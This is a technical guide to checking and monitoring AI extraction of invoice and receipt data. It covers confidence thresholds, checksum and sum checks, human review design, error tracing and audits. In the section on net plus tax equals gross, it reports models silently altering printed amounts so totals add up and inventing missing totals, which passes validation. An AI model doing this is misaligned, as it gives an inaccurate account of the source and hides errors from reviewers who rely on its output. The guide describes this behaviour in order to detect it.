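The guarantee holds even with a poor score, but few or no thresholds will then pass, and nearly all values will go to review. It requires the calibration values to be independent samples from the same population as the values the system will see in use. A new supplier's layout, a different scanner or an updated VLM can break that assumption, and the calculation won't detect the change. The guarantee also covers only the average error rate across all accepted values, so the rate for one field or supplier can be much higher.

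### How the guarantee can fail on real documents

*Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (Gurram, 2026) tested threshold-setting on 13,859 fields that Claude Sonnet 5 had extracted from 800 receipts. The model worked from OCR text and got only 49% of the fields right. Gurram set an error target of 10% and repeatedly split the receipts at random, using half for calibration and half for testing.

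The first problem is that errors cluster within documents. Gurram estimates that, as a result, 1,000 fields provided about as much evidence as 500 independent ones. Jin and colleagues describe no correction for clustering, so their guarantee may be weaker than it looks.

A second problem arises when an operator trains the score and sets the threshold on the same values, because the score looks better on those values than it will on new ones. In Gurram's test, this produced a coverage of 41.6%, but 12.7% of the accepted fields were wrong, and the error rate exceeded the target in 95% of the splits. Using separate documents for the two steps reduced coverage to 26.6% and the error rate to 9.2%.

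The third can come from a software fault. When one signal went missing, hundreds of fields received identical scores. A threshold has to accept or reject them all together, and the coverage that Gurram could guarantee fell from 3.0% to 0.1%.

How much the system could accept depended on the strength of the promise:

| Promise at a 10% target | Coverage | Average error rate | Splits above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
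| Error rate is right on average | 31.8% | 9.6% | 47.5% |
| Learn-Then-Test, treating fields as independent | 17.1% | 6.8% | 3% |
| The same, corrected for clustering | 14.0% | 5.1% | 0% |
| Learn-Then-Test, treating documents as independent | 6.0% | 2.0% | 0% |

The method in the last row rests on the most realistic assumption, but it accepted no fields in almost half of the splits. It also limits the average error rate per document, which isn't quite the same as the share of accepted fields that are wrong.

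The true error rates may be lower. Three people checked 149 fields that a version of the first method had accepted and found two wrong, or 1.3%. Gurram attributes the gap to automatic labels that marked some correct values as wrong. But only 21% of the supposed errors on these receipts were correct values, which would reduce the 9.6% error rate to about 7.6%. Unless those mislabelled values were concentrated among the accepted fields, something else must explain the rest of the gap.

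### Whether a 5% or 10% target suits payments

Applied to 10,000 fields, the OCBC results for the advertising forms would look like this:

| Error target | Accepted | Wrong, at most | Sent to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7,080 | 708 | 2,920 |
| 5% | 4,130 | about 206 | 5,870 |

Neither target suits payments. If each error cost €400, the 708 errors at the 10% target would cost €283,200, while having a person review all 7,080 accepted values would cost €1,770. At the 5% target, the errors would cost about €82,600 and the reviews about €1,030. Even if reviewers caught every error, accepting values without review would save money only if an error cost less than €2.50 on average at a 10% error rate, or less than €5 at a 5% error rate. Either target might be fine for a search index.

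The average error rate also understates the error rate among the least certain accepted values. Raising the error limit from 5% to 10% adds 2,950 accepted values. If the error rate reaches the limit in both cases, about 502 of the added values, or 17%, are wrong.

A payment system might need an error rate below 0.1%. By the rule of three, showing this takes about 3,000 independent cases with no errors. These must all be values the system would accept at the chosen threshold, so a company whose system accepts 50% of values would need to label about 6,000 totals.

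Stricter targets are more realistic for a specialised model on one kind of document. *Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records* (Munim, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Bangladeshi government offices already use. The system uses a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on about 130,000 pages. Each field's score is the probability of its least probable token, and a page qualifies for a quick check if every field scores at least 0.99 and the page breaks no validation rule.

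On index pages from 15 villages that the model hadn't seen, 52.8% qualified for acceptance without review, and 99.3% of those were right in every field. In five of the villages, though, that share was below 99%. Munim and colleagues suggest starting each new village with a stricter threshold.

The results also show why a margin for chance is useful. The lowest threshold that reached 99% accuracy on a separate set of villages reached only 98.7% on the test villages. A threshold that allowed for statistical uncertainty reached 99.2%, though it passed 54.5% of the pages instead of 70.2%. Even so, the offices don't accept any page without review. A person looks at every quick-check page, and a second person approves every record.

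### The IBAN check

Some values carry their own test. An IBAN, the international format for bank account numbers, contains two check digits. To test the example BE68 5390 0754 7034:

1. Move the first four characters to the end, giving 539007547034BE68.
2. Replace each letter with a number, starting from A = 10. B becomes 11 and E becomes 14, giving 539007547034111468.
3. Divide by 97. The remainder must be 1, and here it is.

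If the system misreads the 3 in the last group as an 8, the remainder is 90 and the check fails. The check catches any error in one digit, because such an error changes the number by 1 to 9 times a power of ten, which 97 never divides evenly. It also catches any swap of two digits. More complicated errors pass by chance about one time in 97.

An IBAN's checksum doesn't show whose account it is. If an invoice lists the customer's IBAN for a refund as well as the supplier's, and the software captures the customer's by mistake, it will still pass. A fraudster's IBAN on a forged invoice will pass too. The software should therefore also compare the IBAN with the one already on file for that supplier.

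Checks like this did not affect the OCBC results because none of the test documents contained identifiers with check digits. Jin and colleagues expect these checks to help more on documents such as trade orders.

### Net plus tax equals gross

For an invoice with a net amount of €1,000, tax of €210 and a gross total of €1,210, the check is:

net + tax − gross = 1,000 + 210 − 1,210 = 0

If the system misreads the gross total as 1,270, the result is −60 and the invoice goes to review. However, several kinds of error leave the result at zero:

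| What went wrong | Net | Tax | Gross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net and tax are in each other's fields | 210 | 1,000 | 1,210 |
| The first 1 is misread as a 7 in both amounts | 7,000 | 210 | 7,210 |
| Every amount is 1,000 times too large | 1,000,000 | 210,000 | 1,210,000 |
| The page shows a gross total of 1,250, and the model "corrects" it | 1,000 | 210 | 1,210 |

*When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026) describes the scaling error in office files instead of scans. The text extracted from a spreadsheet contained a total 1,000 times larger than the one shown on screen. Claude Opus 5.5 checked the total against the line items, which had the same scaling error, and concluded that it was right.

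A faulty invoice is a worse case, because a model that correctly copies 1,250 fails the check and goes to review, while one that changes it to 1,210 passes. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama found this tendency to alter figures so that they add up in most of the models they tested on false equations, and *From Recognition to Reasoning* found it on real receipts. When a receipt showed no total, models sometimes added up the items and returned the result, which always passes such a check.

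The prompt may make models more likely to adjust amounts. In the OCBC study, it included the rule that gross equals net plus tax, to help the models tell the amounts apart, and an instruction to copy each amount exactly as printed. Nobody tested whether the rule led the models to adjust amounts, but an operator could easily test this with documents that contain deliberately wrong totals.

A second reading of the total alone is a better safeguard. The software can crop out the line items or use a traditional OCR engine, then compare the result with the first reading. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama's models often read a digit correctly when asked for it alone but changed it when writing the whole equation. A failed check doesn't prove a misreading, since the supplier may have made the mistake. The reviewer should record the printed amount and raise the discrepancy separately.

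### Whether reviewers notice errors

Sending a value for human review helps only if the reviewer notices when it is wrong. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors.

Part of the explanation may be automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines this as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it, and reports that its strength seems to depend on the task, the interface and who is accountable. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine studies found automation bias and four didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had little stake in the result. The bias was much weaker or absent when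 experts did tasks from their own jobs, so an experienced accounts clerk may be less prone to it than these experiments suggest.

Munim and colleagues provide the most relevant evidence, since their operators checked extracted records against scans. Four operators worked about three times as fast when checking drafts as when typing, without losing accuracy. For the index pages, 59 of 60 checked drafts were completely right, compared with 56 of 60 typed pages. But the test was too short to measure whether people start confirming drafts without looking after months of mostly correct ones. None of these studies compares fluent errors with garbled ones on scanned documents. Where the scan has "Hause", reviewers probably miss "House" more often than "H@use", but how much more often is unknown.

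A reviewer who sees only the extracted line items can't notice that one is missing. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) notes, in a discussion of legal work, that an output doesn't show what was left out, so finding an omission means redoing the work. The review screen therefore has to show the whole table on the page, and the reviewer could count its rows before seeing the model's list.

### Review designs that help

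Having people decide before they see a suggestion reduces over-reliance on it, according to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). For a payment total, the reviewer could type the amount from the image while the model's value stays hidden, and the software could then compare the two.

This is double entry, with the model supplying one of the two entries. Double entry again beat checking by eye in *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods* (Barchard, Freeman and colleagues, 2019), in which 412 students looked for planted errors. The researchers suggest having a new person resolve mismatches, to keep attention on the original page instead of on making the two entries agree. Double entry is slower, so it makes most sense for a few short fields where errors are costly, such as totals and account numbers. It can still miss an error if the model and the typist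 misread a smudged digit in the same way.

Explanations are less dependable. *Trusting the Tool* reports that they can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. An enlarged crop of the page next to the value makes checking easy, but a generated paragraph defending the value probably doesn't.

Warnings may help too. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) reports that interfaces designed to support checking, including ones with warnings, often improved error detection or speed. A specific warning, such as "the OCR engine read 1,430", gives the reviewer a definite value to check. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of errors in US food benefits, similarly distinguishes specific flags from cases where staff must search for errors that may not exist. However, the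 simulation assumes that reviewers correct 80% of flagged errors, so this figure is not evidence of how well real reviewers perform.

An organisation can measure its own reviewers' performance. Lonkar proposes recording four outcomes: the reviewer corrects a wrong value, accepts a wrong value, changes a right value, or passes an unclear case to someone else. To count accepted errors, the operator has to know which values are wrong, for example by planting some errors in the review queue and removing them afterwards. If reviewers catch 30 of 40 planted errors in totals, k in the cost rule is about 0.75, and the threshold for a €400 error is 1 − 0.25/(0.75 × 400), or about 99.9%.

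## Tracing a wrong value to its cause and keeping watch after launch

Suppose the total on an invoice is 1,480.00 euros, but the accounting record has 1,430.00, and the supplier asks for the missing 50 euros. Finding the cause takes longer than correcting the record, but it shows whether the same fault affected other invoices. How to find it depends on the kind of system that read the page.

### The wrong total in a pipeline

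A pipeline passes a result from each step to the next. If the operator has saved these results, the faulty step is the first one that received the right information and passed on something wrong:

| What to inspect | What the operator finds | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Stored scan | The 8 already looks like a 3 | Scanner, compression or the paper itself |
| Black-and-white version | The left side of the 8 has disappeared | Image clean-up |
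| Detected box | The box cuts through the digits or includes the line above | Layout or line detection |
| Recognised text and scores | The crop shows a clear 8, but the text has a 3 | Character recognition |
| Final field | The text has 1,480.00, but the record has 1,430.00 | Field rule or a later correction |

To confirm the diagnosis, the operator can correct that step's output by hand and rerun the later steps. If the total is still wrong, there is a second fault.

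Sometimes an OCR engine reads every digit correctly but outputs the text in the wrong order. On a receipt in Anvari's tests, the engine put the first price before the first item, so each later price moved up a line. In that order, lemon tea appears to cost 28.000 instead of 25.000, and the last item appears to cost 88.000, which is the receipt's total.

Jayaraman (2026), in *Where Does an On-Device Prescription Reader Lose Medications?*, traced errors through a phone app that runs OCR on a photograph, uses a small language model to pick out the medications, and then applies a set of rules. On 49 photographs of 15 invented prescriptions, the app found only 6 of 76 medications. Jayaraman assigned each miss to the first step that lost the medication. Of the 45 handwritten medications, a quality check rejected the photographs of 30, the OCR text lacked another 13, and only two reached the language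 model in readable form. On typed sheets, 22 of the 25 misses came from the language model, which often picked text from the clinic's header.

Much of the trouble with handwriting came from a programming fault. The software cropped each line with an upright rectangle, which fits a sloping line badly. In one case, a line 50 pixels high became a crop 120 pixels high that included part of the heading, and the recogniser returned nothing. Fixing the crops raised the number of handwritten drug names in the OCR text from 14 to 34, but the app's final output still included only one of them because the quality check and later steps lost the rest.

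One rule was also overwriting correct values. To guard against invented numbers, it replaced the model's dosage details with numbers found within 50 characters of the drug's name. On one sheet this range reached the next drug, and the rule changed atorvastatin from once a day to twice. When a larger language model did the extraction, all five dosage errors came from this rule, though anyone who saw only the final output would probably have blamed the model.

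Jayaraman could test each repair because the app had saved the photographs and the OCR text. An earlier comparison, which used a different set of photographs for each OCR engine, had suggested that the better engine gave worse results. On identical photographs the better engine was slightly ahead, though the difference could have been due to chance, and Jayaraman withdrew the earlier claim. The study covers one writer and one phone, and Jayaraman tested the repairs on the same photographs that had revealed the faults. Its method is a good model for other investigations, but its percentages don't apply to other systems.

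### The wrong total in a vision-language model

A VLM that extracts a field's value directly from the image leaves no intermediate results to inspect, but the operator can still change the input and see whether the output changes.

The first step is to repeat the original request about ten times, because the output may vary by chance. If the model writes 1,430.00 in six of ten runs on the full page and in three of ten on a crop, the crop may have made no difference, because a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 37% of the time.

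| Test | Result | What it suggests | What it doesn't prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop the image to the total | 1,480.00 | The rest of the page misled the model, or the digits were too small | Which of the two it was |
| Enlarge the whole page | 1,480.00 | The digits were too small | That the rest of the page had no influence |
| Send the other text on the page without the image | 1,430.00 | The model can produce the wrong total without seeing the printed one | That it ignored the image the first time |
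| Compare with OCR text | The OCR text has 1,480.00 | The print is legible and the VLM got it wrong | That the OCR engine is right |
| Raise one line item by 100 on a copy | 1,530.00 | The model adds up the items | That it does so on other invoices |

Cropping removes the surrounding text and usually gives the digits more pixels, since many systems shrink a full page before reading it. Whiting out everything except the total, while keeping the page the same size, removes only the text. *SciEGQA* (2025) reports that a badly placed crop can make a model answer incorrectly when it could otherwise have answered correctly. A person should therefore draw the crop and leave a margin around the amount.

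Editing the page also needs a control. If the model's total changes after someone edits a line item, the operator should make a similar edit to the supplier's address. If that also changes the total, the model may be reacting to the edit itself rather than adding up the line items.

De Grandis, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) used a similar test in *DocAttriBench* to find the part of a page that supports an answer. They covered one part at a time and measured how much less probable the answer became. With the InternVL2.5 model, covering the selected part roughly halved the average probability of each token in the answer, while covering a random part reduced it by about 16%. A different model, Qwen2.5-VL, had selected the parts, so the result isn't simply circular. The test can also show which part of the page affects a wrong answer. If covering the line items changes a wrong total and covering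 the logo doesn't, the line items are the likely cause.

Some models accept a location in the prompt. *GutenOCR* (2026) describes one that can read the text inside a given box or find every line containing a given string. Prompting with a box is a quick way to get a second reading, but the rest of the page is still in the input and can influence the result.

Asking the model why it wrote 1,430.00 doesn't reveal the cause. The reply is new text generated from the page, the question and the wrong value, and it can sound convincing whether or not it is true. You can test this by asking why the model wrote 1,460.00, a value it never returned. If it explains that value too, its explanations aren't reliable evidence of what caused the error.

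### How accurate the location of a value is

A link from the value to its place on the page makes both diagnoses faster. The VLM can provide this link by writing the coordinates of a box along with the value, or software can search the OCR words for the value and use the matching word's box.

Researchers usually score a box by intersection over union:

IoU = area inside both boxes / area inside at least one of them

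An IoU of 1 is a perfect match. Suppose the correct box around the total is 34 pixels high. A box of the same size that sits 17 pixels too low shares half its area with the correct one, so its IoU is 17/51, or 0.33. A box one full line too low has an IoU of zero and may contain a different amount.

VLMs have scored badly at giving boxes that show where a value is on the page. *ExStrucTiny* (Sibue, Muñoz Garza and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 VLMs on extracting values from business documents and giving the page and box for each. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, named the right page for 84.3% of the values, but its boxes had an average overlap (IoU) of only 0.144 with the correct ones. That average counts missed values as zero, and the model scored 74.8 out of 100 on a separate measure of closeness, so many of its boxes were probably near the right place. In a table, though, a box that is slightly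 off may mark the wrong row.

People don't draw identical boxes either. In *ViDoRe V3* (2026), boxes that different people drew around the same evidence had an average IoU of about 0.50. Even on pages where people agreed closely, Gemini 3 Pro did much worse than they did.

On long documents, the larger problem is citing the wrong passage. *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on questions about PDFs averaging 41 pages. GPT-5.4's answers scored 87.1 out of 100, but only 59.0% of its responses combined a correct answer with a suitable location. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest on this combined measure, at 76.0%, and the best open model reached 22.5%. Roughly drawn boxes accounted for at most 5% of the failures, while a wrong page or a wrong element on the page accounted for 35% to 52%. Finding a total on a one-page invoice is easier, and newer models such as GPT-6 and Gemini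 4 may do better.

De Grandis and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on about 285,000 examples, which raised the share of responses with both a correct answer and a correct box from 9.4% to 37.0%. But the model's answers became less accurate on four of the seven test sets.

In *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels*, Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026) had six open VLMs either give the coordinates of the supporting text or quote it so that separate software could search the page for the quotation. The models located at most 8.1% of the necessary evidence with coordinates and 25.9% to 46.9% with quotations. Quoting and searching is clearly the better choice for open models. However, the search always returned some region, so even an invented quotation got a plausible location.

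Matching a field to OCR words carries the same risk. If the software tolerates one wrong character, it will link the VLM's 1,430.00 to the printed 1,480.00 and report a match. For amounts, the software should standardise the format and then require an exact match.

A correctly placed bounding box doesn't prove that the model read the value correctly. The box can surround the printed 1,480.00 while the extracted field contains 1,430.00. A reviewer can use the box to find the number but still has to check the digits.

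### Why identical requests can give different answers

Most VLM services have a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token, but the same request may still give different outputs. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* describes responses at temperature zero as "mostly deterministic" and promises only a best effort to repeat a response when the customer fixes the random seed. Anthropic's developer documentation also warns that results at zero are not fully deterministic.

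The main cause seems to be that servers process several customers' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. The batch size can change the order in which the computer adds numbers, and the order can affect the result because the computer rounds slightly at each addition. For example, standard computer arithmetic gives 0.6000000000000001 for 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 if it adds the first two numbers first, and 0.6 if it adds the last two first. Willison (2025) quotes this explanation from the company Thinking Machines Lab, and *The Token Not Taken* (2026) adds that the calculation can be perfectly repeatable for a given batch.

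Such tiny differences matter only when two tokens are almost equally probable. If a smudged digit has a 50.01% chance of being a 3 and a 49.99% chance of being an 8, rounding can make the 8 more probable. The model then predicts every later token from different text. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that token probabilities vary most between runs when they are between about 0.2 and 0.8, and hardly at all near 0 or 1. A clear digit should therefore be much more stable than a smudged one.

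Results can vary widely on other tasks. *RICoT* (2026) had a model divide scanned pages into separate documents at a temperature of 0.001. Across five runs, the number of documents changed for 92 of 205 batches of pages. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two runs at temperature zero with the same seed agreed less on the legal issues in court judgments (F1 of 78.3%) than two human experts did (88.1%). Models that reason before answering may vary further, because their reasoning may be sampled at random even at temperature zero. In *A Deterministic Evidence Layer for Vision-Language Autism Screening from Naturalistic Home Video* (2026), the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro differed by up to 7 percentage points over five identical runs, though this is only three of the 43 video clips. All three tasks require more judgement than copying a printed total, so data capture results probably vary less.

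An organisation that runs its own model can avoid most of this. Jayaraman's original app gave identical output across three runs for each of the 52 photographs tested. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), large servers can also repeat output exactly, with some loss of speed.

### When a provider changes or withdraws a model

Some newer models don't allow a temperature of zero. OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* says that OpenRouter ignores the temperature setting for Claude Opus 4.7. The Griptape software library treats the setting as unsupported in all Opus models from version 4.7 on and all Sonnet models from version 5.0 on.

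A new model version can also break the software around it. Many systems get fields in a fixed format by forcing the model to call a tool, which here means filling in a predefined form. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* explains that the model rejects these requests with an error. The model's responses may also start with a reasoning block whose text is empty by default. A program that reads the first block as the answer would then find no text, and the operator might see only an increase in missing fields.

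Customers may not learn of every change. Cohere, another provider, warns that "under-the-hood" updates may stop a fixed seed from reproducing earlier output. A dated model name, such as claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929, gives customers more control than a general name that can later point to a newer model. Anthropic advises customers to test a new version before using it in production.

A vendor can still withdraw a dated version. Google retired its older document processors in June 2026, and customers who used them had to switch. After a withdrawal, nobody can rerun the old model to investigate an error, so the saved output is the only evidence left. It makes sense to have a tested replacement ready. An organisation that has downloaded an open model can keep running it.

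### The record to keep

For each captured value, the system should store enough to repeat the reading and to find out who or what changed the value afterwards:

| Item | What to store |
|---|---|
| Image | The original scan and the version sent to the model, after any cropping or shrinking |
| Model | Exact version, provider, settings and the version of the surrounding software |
| Prompt | The full text, with any examples and the required output format |
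| Raw output | Everything the model returned, before any rule changed it |
| Location | Page and box, and whether the model wrote the box or software matched it |
| Checks | OCR text, scores, validation results and the acceptance threshold in force |
| Review | Values before and after, the reviewer, the time and the reason for the change |

It is easy to forget to save the model's raw output, but without it an operator can't tell whether the model misread the value or a rule overwrote a correct reading, as happened with the atorvastatin dose. These records contain names, addresses and bank details, so the organisation also needs to limit access to them and set a date for deleting them.

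### Audits of accepted values

Many organisations review the values with the lowest confidence. This is a good way to find errors, but it doesn't measure how many reach the accounts. Suppose a system captures 10,000 values. It accepts 9,000, of which 0.5% are wrong, and sends 1,000 to review, of which 10% are wrong. The reviewers see 100 errors, but another 45 are already in the records, and checking more low-confidence values won't find them. If an update doubled the error rate among accepted values, the review queue might not change.

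Jayaraman's app shows how a confidence score can miss a serious failure. Its quality check averaged the confidence scores of all the characters on the page. The software detected no prescription line in 15 photographs, but 11 of them passed the check because the rest of the text was easy to read.

The remedy is to audit accepted values at random, whatever their scores. The auditor should type each value from the image before seeing the stored one. If 0.5% of accepted values are wrong, a monthly audit of 200 values has a 63% chance of finding at least one error, and an audit of 600 has a 95% chance.

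The operator also needs a rule for when to investigate. If 200 values are checked each month, an alarm set at four errors would go off by chance in about 2% of months. If the error rate rose to 2%, the alarm would have a 57% chance of going off in the first month. Important fields such as totals should have their own, larger samples. Sampling stored values can't reveal a line item that was never captured, so some audits should compare a whole document with its record.

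### Fixed test pages and alarms

A fixed set of test pages shows whether a change to the system has made it worse. The set should include ordinary documents, the planted cases described earlier, and blank pages, where a model may invent text, as in the case Li and colleagues report. The operator should rerun the set after every change to the model, prompt, scanner settings or rules, and on a schedule in case the provider has changed something without notice.

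Each page needs several runs to show how much the results normally vary. *RICoT* treats differences smaller than that variation as inconclusive, and an operator can do the same. Comparing values field by field is safer than comparing averages, since a new version may read dates better and totals worse. Changing one thing at a time makes the cause of a difference much easier to find. Fixed pages can't reveal problems with a new supplier's layout, so they don't replace random audits.

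Automatic alarms can catch the more obvious failures within hours:

| Alarm | Possible cause |
|---|---|
| Output far shorter than the OCR text | Missing passage or refusal |
| Output far longer than the OCR text | Repetition loop or invented text |
| More empty fields than usual for one supplier | New layout or a broken output format |
| Fewer line items than usual | Missing rows |
| Sudden change in the share of values sent to review | Change in the model or its scores |
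| More corrections by reviewers | New kind of error |

Before scoring, Lee and colleagues used similar filters to exclude any page whose output had fewer than 20 characters or opened with a phrase such as "I'm sorry". The same rules would work as alarms, although a blank page would set off the first one. Separate alarms for each supplier and scanner are more useful than one for the whole system, because a failure that affects 2% of documents hardly moves the overall average.

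None of these alarms would have caught the 1,430.00, which has the right length and format. When an audit or a complaint reveals such an error, the operator can send similar values to review until the fault is fixed. The operator can then use the stored model and software versions to find every value that the faulty version accepted, and check those with the most money at stake first.
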